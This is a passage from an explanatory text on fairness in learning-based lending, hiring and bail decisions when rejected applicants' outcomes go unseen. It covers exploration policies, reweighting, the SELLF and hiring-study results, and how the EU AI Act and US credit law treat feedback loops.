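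Suppose a bank earns 0.3 on a repaid loan and loses 0.7 on a default, so it breaks even at a 70 per cent chance of repayment. Its model estimates that members of group A in a certain score band repay 60 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 75 per cent. The bank therefore refuses them all. Retraining the model every night doesn't correct the estimate, because the bank gets no repayment data on people it refuses.

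Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*. They consider a bank that always makes the same decision about applicants with the same features, and whose first rule is stricter than the best one. They call an update non-exploring if it accepts nobody the previous rule would have refused. If every update is non-exploring, the bank never reaches the best rule, however many loans it makes. Even if each update has a 0.1 per cent chance of accepting applicants the previous rule would have refused, the bank still has about a 95 per cent chance of using the wrong rule after 50 rounds.

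The theorem covers learning methods that change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, and it applies once those errors reach zero. Other methods extrapolate. A logistic regression fitted to borrowers with scores above 650 also produces a prediction for someone with 600, so the bank may end up lending to people it used to refuse, though not necessarily to those who would repay. Kilbertus and colleagues used American credit scores to simulate a new bank that lent to applicants above an initial cut-off, fitted a logistic regression to the repayments, and then used the model's predictions to decide who got loans. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was essentially useless, and more data from above the cut-off did not help, although the rule did satisfy demographic parity. Lower initial cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal profits.

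### Accepting some applicants at random

A bank can learn about the kinds of applicants it would otherwise reject by giving every kind some chance of a loan, which Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy. The bank then reweights the outcomes as the ELF algorithm does. If it accepts one in 20 people from a score band, each of their repayments or defaults counts 20 times. With enough data, the bank can get as close as it likes to the best lending rule, whether it picks applicants at random or accepts every twentieth one in the band.

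If 2,000 people in the misjudged band apply each year and the bank accepts 5 per cent of them, it makes 100 loans. About 75 borrowers repay instead of the 60 the bank expected, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The bank can then lend to the whole band and earn 100 units a year. If its low estimate had been correct, the test would have cost it 10 units.

Random decisions help the bank learn only when they accept applicants it would otherwise refuse, because a refusal produces no outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which accepts everyone who scores above a cutoff and accepts others with a probability that falls from nearly 50 per cent just below the cutoff towards zero at lower scores. The very small probabilities create a statistical problem, since a borrower accepted with a 1 per cent chance is weighted as 100 people.

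They tested exploring policies in simulated release decisions, using records of offenders in Broward County, Florida. The policies did slightly worse than a fixed threshold at first, but after about 100 of the 200 rounds their cumulative results were better. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other offenders, although no fairness rule was in force. But the simulation treats the recorded rearrests as the full truth, when those records probably suffer from selective labels too. It also draws every round from the same population, which never changes, so it cannot measure how release or detention affects people later.

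A decision-maker may not need to explore on purpose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points to theoretical work in which small amounts of randomness or variety among people provide enough exploration. For example, if a bank accepts some members of group A with unusual job histories, it may learn enough from them to reassess others. This does not help a group from which the bank accepts nobody. The paper also notes that several algorithms with different criteria together explore more than one algorithm does. By the same reasoning, a firm whose recruiters vary in strictness already explores a little, and could lose that variation if it hands all their decisions to a single model.

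Credit scorers also use reject inference, which assigns probable outcomes to rejected applicants. The method in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) labels some of them with a simple logistic regression, keeps only the high-confidence labels, and deliberately adds more bad borrowers than good ones to the training data. Adding more bad borrowers is sensible if rejected applicants are in fact riskier. But the labels come from a model trained on accepted applicants, so they can't show that the bank was wrong about a group it has always refused.

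### How guessed outcomes can hide a gap

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a policy is fair. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group B would repay and 30 of 100 in group A. The bank lends to 50 people in B, of whom 40 repay, and 25 in A, of whom 20 repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 80 per cent in both groups, although the rates among all applicants would differ by 30 points.

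*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a zero gap between groups among accepted applicants does not guarantee fairness overall, whether fairness means equal qualification rates, equally accurate decisions or equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is the extreme case because it compares the approval rates of good borrowers, and among accepted applicants that rate is always 100 per cent in each group. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it depends only on decisions.

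If the bank fills in the missing outcomes with a predictor, the gap it measures in qualification rates is

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + r_B\,\epsilon_B - r_A\,\epsilon_A.$$

Here $\Delta$ is B's true qualification rate minus A's, and $r$ is the share of a group that the bank rejects. The error $\epsilon$ is the predicted success rate of the group's rejected members minus their true success rate.

Let 70 per cent of B and 50 per cent of A be qualified, a true gap of 0.20. The bank rejects 60 per cent of A. The predictor overstates the success of A's rejected members by one third, in probability, and makes no error for B. The measured gap is

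$$0.20 - 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

In group A, 35 of the 40 accepted members would repay, as would 15 of the 60 rejected members. The predictor estimates that 35 of the rejected members would repay instead of 15, which raises A's total from 50 to 70 and makes it equal to B's.

The measured gap can shrink even when the predictor makes the same error for both groups. If it overstated the success of rejected people by 10 points in each group, and the bank rejected 60 per cent of A but only 20 per cent of B, the measured gap would shrink by 4 points. Training can make matters worse, because a learner that minimises the measured gap may learn to reject more of the weaker group. With the error of one third for A, a bank that rejected 30 per cent of A would measure a gap of 0.10, and it could reduce this to zero by rejecting 60 per cent.

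The same error distorts other measures differently. The bank in the example approves 35 of A's 50 good borrowers, or 70 per cent. After the bank fills in the missing outcomes, it appears to have approved 35 of 70, or 50 per cent. If it also approves 70 per cent of B's good borrowers, it meets equal opportunity exactly but measures a violation of 20 percentage points.

### Accepting more people to make the guesses reliable

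The paper's algorithm, SELLF, tries to control both the measured gap and the error in the guesses. If the designer tolerates a true gap of 0.05, it is enough to keep the measured gap and the distortion from guessing each below 0.025. The limits are tighter for equal opportunity. The distortion is hard to control because it depends on how wrong the predictor is about rejected people, whose outcomes nobody sees.

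SELLF estimates that error from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. If applicants of a certain type make up 30 per cent of the rejected and 3 per cent of the accepted, each accepted applicant of that type counts ten times. SELLF includes everyone accepted under any policy so far, which makes the weights less extreme. For example, someone with a 10 per cent chance of acceptance under each of ten successive policies has a 65 per cent chance of being accepted at least once.

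The learner trains the predictor on the reweighted outcomes while it trains the lending policy with PPO. It uses advantage regularisation to penalise a measured gap above half the tolerance. It also adds a penalty that grows with the squared weights, which discourages the policy from rejecting a kind of applicant it has rarely accepted, especially if it rejects much of that group. This pushes the learner to accept more people. A moderate weight penalty produced the smallest true gap in accuracy. A larger one made the learner accept too many people and produced the biggest gap, because if a bank accepts everyone, its accuracy for each group equals that group's qualification rate.

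The most important comparison is with the version of A-PPO that has access to every outcome. The table shows the true disparity, averaged over time, and the points gained or lost from a starting balance of 1,000.

| Environment | PPO, reward only | A-PPO, sees every outcome | SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.38, +625 | 0.05, +157 | 0.03, +246 |
| Criminal justice | 0.09, −1 | 0.08, −80 | 0.05, −9 |
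| School admissions | 0.15, +220 | 0.12, +69 | 0.12, +132 |

In all three environments, SELLF was at least as fair as the fully informed learner, A-PPO, and collected more reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing outcomes, because the two learners also have different objectives, and A-PPO's has no term that encourages acceptance. In lending, SELLF accepted more people, which by itself tends to narrow an equal-opportunity gap. A cleaner test would measure how much SELLF improved when given the missing outcomes. The experiment does show that a learner can control the true gap without seeing it, although in lending SELLF made about 60 per cent less profit than the reward-only learner.

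The theory requires that anyone the bank might reject had some chance of acceptance earlier. The researchers also tested a version of SELLF that breaks this condition by always rejecting people whose chance would be below 25 per cent. In lending, this version still kept the gap at 0.05 and earned 326 points, more than full SELLF. A hard limit on exploration may therefore do little harm, though the experiment covers only three simulated populations, and the bank would again learn nothing about people below the limit. Every version trained for 500,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that training a policy by deploying it may be infeasible where decisions are highly consequential, and they suggest adapting the method to historical data.

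### Exploration in a real firm's hiring records

The main test on real selection data comes from recruitment. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants but under 5 per cent of hires.

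Li and colleagues built two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. Both started from the records of 2016 and 2017, predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and updated after every 100 applicants from 2018 on. The supervised learner picked the people with the highest predictions. The exploring learner added a bonus for uncertainty,

$$\text{score} = \hat{p}(x) + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)},$$

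where $\hat p(x)$ is the prediction for someone with features $x$, $\bar x$ is the average applicant and $V$ summarises how much each feature varies in the training data. Unusual applicants get larger bonuses, as unusual actions do in L-UCBFair. If the square root is 0.04 for an applicant with a 9 per cent chance, the score is about 0.17. That beats an applicant with a 12 per cent chance and a square root of 0.01, who scores about 0.14.

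| | Recruiters | Supervised learner | Exploring learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

Both algorithms appear much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but they differ greatly in whom they select. The exploring learner had no diversity target, but it favoured Black and Hispanic applicants, partly because their race was rare in the data and partly because they differed in other ways. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' level, and estimated quality fell slightly.

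They also gave the supervised learner a quota, requiring the people it selected to match the demographic makeup of the applicant pool. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent. However, the quota applied within every window of 100 applicants, from which the firm interviews only five or six, so the learner had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each window, whether it contained several strong ones or none. A quota over a whole year would have been more flexible and might have done better.

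### Estimating how the missing interviews would have gone

The two learners were not used to make live decisions, and many of the people they selected were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated the quality of the learners' selections in three ways.

They began with applicants the firm had interviewed. Among these, the recruiters' preferences did not predict who was hired. The exploring learner and a model of the recruiters each picked their top half. Where they disagreed, the firm had hired 17 per cent of the applicants picked only by the learner and 6 per cent of those picked only by the recruiter model. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but recruiters might still have been good at screening out very weak applicants before the interview.

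The hiring rates of 27 and 32 per cent in the table come from the same kind of reweighting, in which interviewed applicants represent similar people whom the recruiters rejected. The method fails if recruiters acted on information that the researchers lack. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standardised online form.

The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were far more lenient than others. If recruiters knew things about applicants that were missing from the data, the strict ones should have chosen better candidates. They didn't, which supports the reweighting. The random assignment also identifies borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, the firm hired about 8.5 per cent of those the exploring learner scored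 highly and 6.3 per cent of those it scored low. This difference favours the learner but is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence for its large advantage over recruiters comes mainly from the other two methods.

The study also offers less evidence of learning than its title suggests. Each algorithm could learn only from applicants whom it selected and recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Li and colleagues report no visible learning by either algorithm over the 16 months, and the supervised learner's estimated hiring rate was slightly higher overall. To show what exploration can add, they simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants until all of them would have been hired. The exploring learner detected the change much sooner, because the supervised learner selected so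 few Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, the exploring learner drastically cut the number it selected, so exploration does not guarantee a group a share of the selections.

Another limitation is that "quality" here means that the firm decided to hire the applicant and the applicant accepted. If interviewers are biased against a group, even a learner that explores will learn that members of that group do not get hired. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) finds that, in its model, requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist fails to diversify the workforce if the screening algorithm and the hiring managers value much the same things.

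A field trial could settle some of this, but none appears to have let an exploring algorithm choose whom a firm interviewed. *Better Together* (2025) shows that such a trial is feasible. It randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a software job either to a recruiter or to a process that began with an AI interview. Only a quarter of those invited to the AI interview completed it, so a trial would also have to measure how many applicants a new process drives away.

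### Who pays for the experiment

Exploration makes some applicants part of an experiment, and the harm from a failure varies a great deal. An applicant who fails an exploratory interview loses a few hours, and the firm loses its interviewers' time. An applicant who is denied an interview to make room for exploration may lose more. The number of interviews in the hiring study was fixed, so the learner's exploration bonuses gave some applicants interviews that would otherwise have gone to people with better predictions. The Asian share of those selected was 57 per cent under the recruiters and 43 per cent under the exploring learner.

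A failed loan is more serious for the person who receives it. Liu and colleagues assume that repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default subtracts 150. Under that assumption, if 75 of the 100 borrowers given test loans in the misjudged score band repay, their average score rises by about 19 points. If only 60 repay, as the bank predicted, the average falls by 15 points, the bank loses 10 units, and 40 people have a default on their record. A bank could promise not to report defaults on test loans, but borrowers who knew this might repay less often, which would spoil the test. Karlan and Zinman's experiment in South Africa is more encouraging, because the narrowly rejected applicants who were randomly chosen to receive loans were mostly better off for it.

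Refusing to explore also harms people. In the misjudged band, the bank rejects all 2,000 people who apply each year, although 1,500 of them would have repaid. They are harder to notice than 40 defaulters because nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes. This harm is a strong argument for testing borderline cases, where the potential harm to borrowers is small and the bank's estimates are most likely to fall on the wrong side of the approval cutoff, but a much weaker argument for lending to people who will almost certainly default.

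Bail experiments that release more defendants help those who would otherwise wait in jail, but a defendant who reoffends may injure someone outside the experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues reject the simplest design, which would release defendants "by a coin flip", and say that criminal justice needs a wider debate about the ethics of random decisions. Random detention is the easiest to rule out, because jailing someone whom the model considers safe yields no information. Before randomizing release, courts could first let researchers compare defendants who happened to appear before lenient and strict judges, as the hiring study did with recruiters, though they would still learn nothing about people whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

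Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, note that exploration can also lead to different decisions for two people with the same features. Even if exploration produces a better policy for a group, it may treat some individuals unfairly. Customers may not accept chance as a fair way to decide, and research suggests that their reaction depends partly on how familiar the random procedure is. If the decision-maker makes only a few decisions, the learning may also come too late to benefit anyone.

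Lee and colleagues want decision-makers to explore in proportion to their uncertainty about an applicant and their tolerance for risk. They argue that members of a minority should not suffer because past exclusion left the model with little data. Exploring this way gives new opportunities to the people the model has the least data on, but it also gives them more of the loans that fail, so the proposal is easier to defend if the lender absorbs most of the loss.

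None of these limits determines how long a bank should keep testing. If the people in a score band stayed the same, the bank could stop testing that band once it had seen enough repayments. But if its loans and refusals change how people behave, old test results gradually stop applying, and the bank has to keep making some loans that it expects to lose money on.

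## What European and American law asks of systems that keep learning

A bank has little commercial reason to look for mistakes that harm only the people it refuses. From December 2027, the European Union will require the makers of many lending and hiring systems to deal with feedback loops, but it does not specify how to measure them. In the United States, by contrast, a federal regulator in 2026 removed the rule that gave lenders a strong legal reason to measure gaps between groups. It also restricted the programmes through which a bank could favour a disadvantaged group.

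### The European rule on feedback loops

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding school admissions. Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Software that forecasts crime by place, as PredPol did, may fall outside Annex III, because the policing entries there mostly concern individual people.

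Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs, or reduce that risk "as far as possible", and must address any remaining loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

The rule would clearly cover a learner like L-UCBFair if a bank ran it on live applicants. It would not cover Rateike and colleagues' fixed policy, because that policy never learns after release, even though it changes the population. A bank that retrains its model every January is a less clear case. A provider could also escape the rule by freezing its model. Freezing would stop the model's outputs from affecting its training data, but people whom the bank wrongly refused would still return the next year with worse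 finances. Article 10(2) partly fills this gap by requiring providers of any high-risk system trained on data to examine their datasets for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

Article 15(4) also seems to cover feedback loops that run through a system's effects on people. The Act defines input data as the data from which a system produces its output, which for a lending system includes the applicant's credit score. If a wrongful refusal lowers that score, a biased output has influenced a later input.

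The word "biased" further narrows Article 15(4). In the earlier two-state example, the bank lends to everyone, yet 50 per cent of group A and 67 per cent of group B end up in high standing, because the same loan helps A's members less. Those decisions are hard to call biased, so the article probably requires nothing of this bank, even though the gap grows with every round.

The duty also falls on the system's developer. Deman (2026), a working paper on EU law, places feedback loops in the stage when an organisation uses the system. A software company that supplies banks therefore has to anticipate loops that depend on how each bank sets its cut-offs and whom it refuses.

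### How far "as far as possible" goes

A bank could remove biased feedback by approving applicants at random, but its credit model would then be useless. The EU AI Act's duty to reduce such feedback "as far as possible" can hardly require this, since Article 8 tells providers to take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art. A reasonable reading is that a provider must use known remedies that fit the purpose, such as small amounts of exploration or reweighted data, and be able to justify not using others. Lawyers are still working out how much a provider must do. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes "conceptual tests" for judging whether mitigation is appropriate and up to date.

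Article 15(4) does not specify a measure of disparity, a number of rounds, a tolerated gap or a test. The three banks in the opening section each have yearly gaps that add up to 50 points. The bank whose gap widens from 2 points to 22 is the most likely to have a harmful loop, but an inspector who looked only at the first year would rank it the fairest. The bank with a steady gap of 10 points might comply, since nothing suggests that its decisions are feeding back.

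One reason to leave the choice of fairness measure open is that a single compulsory measure would do harm in some populations, as demographic parity can in lending. But the provider can then choose a measure that makes its system look fairer than it is. For example, a bank that checked equal opportunity only among the applicants it accepted would report a gap of zero every year. Article 15(2) only requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, as appropriate.

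### Monitoring and sensitive data

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release. A recital to the Act describes this monitoring as key to addressing risks from systems that continue to learn. It also mentions reporting serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Regular monitoring matters more here than incident reports, because a gap that widens by half a point a year may never produce an event that anyone recognises as an incident.

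Monitoring a gap between ethnic groups requires data on who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts its use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, widened the exception for finding and correcting bias. The new Article 4a covers both providers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them, such as banks. They may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. For the newly included organisations, the article mentions feedback loops as a particular reason to look for bias, but states that it creates no obligation to do so.

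Two of the conditions fit long-term fairness badly. The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A gap between groups might close in year three and reopen in year eight, and by then the bank might have no record of who belonged to which group. The organisation also must not share the data with other parties. Read strictly, this would stop a bank from sending ethnicity records to the software company that has to fix the model.

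### Dates and missing standards

The Omnibus postponed Article 15 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

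Systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus does not specify whether learning counts as a change of design. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, changes that a provider planned and documented at the initial assessment are not a substantial modification. If regulators applied the same reasoning to the exemption, a bank could launch a learning system in November 2027 and run it for years without being subject to the rule on learning systems. The counter-argument is that a system launched before the deadline has not had that assessment, so nobody has approved its planned changes.

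The legislators' main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In October 2025, the European standards bodies took exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The standard on quality management, EN 18286, has been published, but those on bias (prEN 18283) and risk management (prEN 18228) are still under development, according to a list on the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that following even a published standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

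Official guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that guidelines on how to meet the obligations would follow. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template. Guidance issued on that date would leave providers three months before the Annex III rules apply.

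### Disparate impact in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants based on race, sex, age and several other traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B. American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, while disparate impact is applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without an adequate business justification.

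Most harmful feedback loops would be cases of disparate impact. A bank that underestimates the creditworthiness of group A and refuses its members never collects the repayment data that would correct its estimate. This can happen even if the bank intends no harm and its model doesn't include race. For decades Regulation B recognised disparate impact claims through an "effects test", which gave lenders reason to compare approval rates across groups and look for less harmful rules.

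In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to curb disparate-impact liability. The CFPB proposed removing the effects test that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). It adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July 2026. The CFPB argues that "on the basis of" does not refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

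Courts may disagree. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May 2026, arguing that Congress intended ECOA to cover disparate impact (Mayer Brown, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports a second suit against the change, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

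Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims in the meantime. The Supreme Court has accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. According to Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending. A bank that makes only personal loans in a state without such protections has much less legal reason to look for a feedback loop than it had a year ago.

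### One lending policy under both systems

Under the policy that did best for group A in the one-round lending example, the bank approves everyone with a 90 per cent chance of repaying, and approves applicants with a 70 per cent chance only if they belong to A. Suppose that A is an ethnic minority, the loans are unsecured personal loans, and the bank is a for-profit company that built the system itself. To keep the system learning, the bank makes a few random test loans and retrains it on the results.

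| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Look for feedback loops and reduce them | Required from 2 December 2027, unless an exemption applies | Allowed; no longer encouraged by Regulation B |
| Record applicants' ethnicity to measure the gap | Allowed if strictly necessary | Mostly forbidden, with exceptions such as self-tests |
| Make test loans at the same odds in both groups | Probably allowed near the cut-off | Probably allowed |
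| Choose one cut-off for everyone with the long-run gap in mind | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, but open to dispute |
| Approve a 70 per cent chance only in A | Doubtful | Forbidden |

Test loans are legally riskier in Europe than the table suggests. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which began to apply in November 2026, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. An applicant with an estimated 60 per cent chance of repaying may pass that test, but one with a 20 per cent chance does not, so a bank could make test loans near its cut-off but not far below it.

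US law also limits how a system can explore. The exploring learner in the hiring study gave larger bonuses to applicants whose features, including race, were rare. A lender that did this would be using race to decide who gets a loan. It could still reward other rare features, such as unusual job histories, unless it had chosen them as a stand-in for race.

### Whether separate cut-offs can be lawful

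The last step in the table is a clear case of disparate treatment, since two applicants who are equally likely to repay get different decisions because of their ethnicity. Most of the long-term policies covered so far, including those from L-UCBFair and Rateike and colleagues, rely on such differences in treatment.

ECOA used to offer lenders a way to do this through "special purpose credit programs", which for-profit companies can run to meet special social needs under standards that the CFPB sets. The 2026 rule forbids these companies to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, and attaches new conditions to the use of other traits such as age, as explained in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026). The CFPB has also withdrawn a 2020 advisory that gave lenders guidance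 on such programmes, Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

The plaintiffs in Washington argue that Congress meant for-profit lenders to have these programmes. Their case is stronger here than on disparate impact, because the statute explicitly mentions such programmes. But the statute also leaves the standards to the CFPB, so a court would have to decide whether a standard can exclude the traits for which lenders most wanted the programmes. Even if the plaintiffs won, programmes based on race could still be challenged under Section 1981, an older civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on that law to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women.

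In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the law professor Pauline Kim argues that designers can take race into account in many ways while building a model, and that not all of them discriminate against anyone. Checking a model's errors by race and collecting better data on a neglected group are very different from adding points to an individual's score. Her argument is a convincing defence of measuring gaps and repairing bad estimates, but it does not extend to separate cut-offs for people whom the bank already judges accurately.

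European law is slightly more permissive. The EU's directive on racial equality covers access to services and allows measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. In employment cases about sex, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted a preference for women over equally qualified men, as long as employers also consider each candidate individually. The bank's policy resembles this, since it prefers A only among people with the same chance of repaying. However, the bank applies its preference automatically, and the directive refers to measures that member states adopt, so a bank acting on its own would be taking a risk. Article 4a offers little help, because it permits using ethnicity data to correct bias but does not address using it permanently in decisions.

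The safest alternative under both legal systems is to approve applicants with a 70 per cent chance of repaying, whatever their group. In the example, A's mean score rises by 6.75 points, as it does under separate cut-offs. But the bank also has to make 156 loss-making loans to members of B, which reduces its profit of 245 units by 100 instead of 22. B's mean score rises by 33 points, so the gap grows by 26.25 points, the same as if the bank had maximised its profit.
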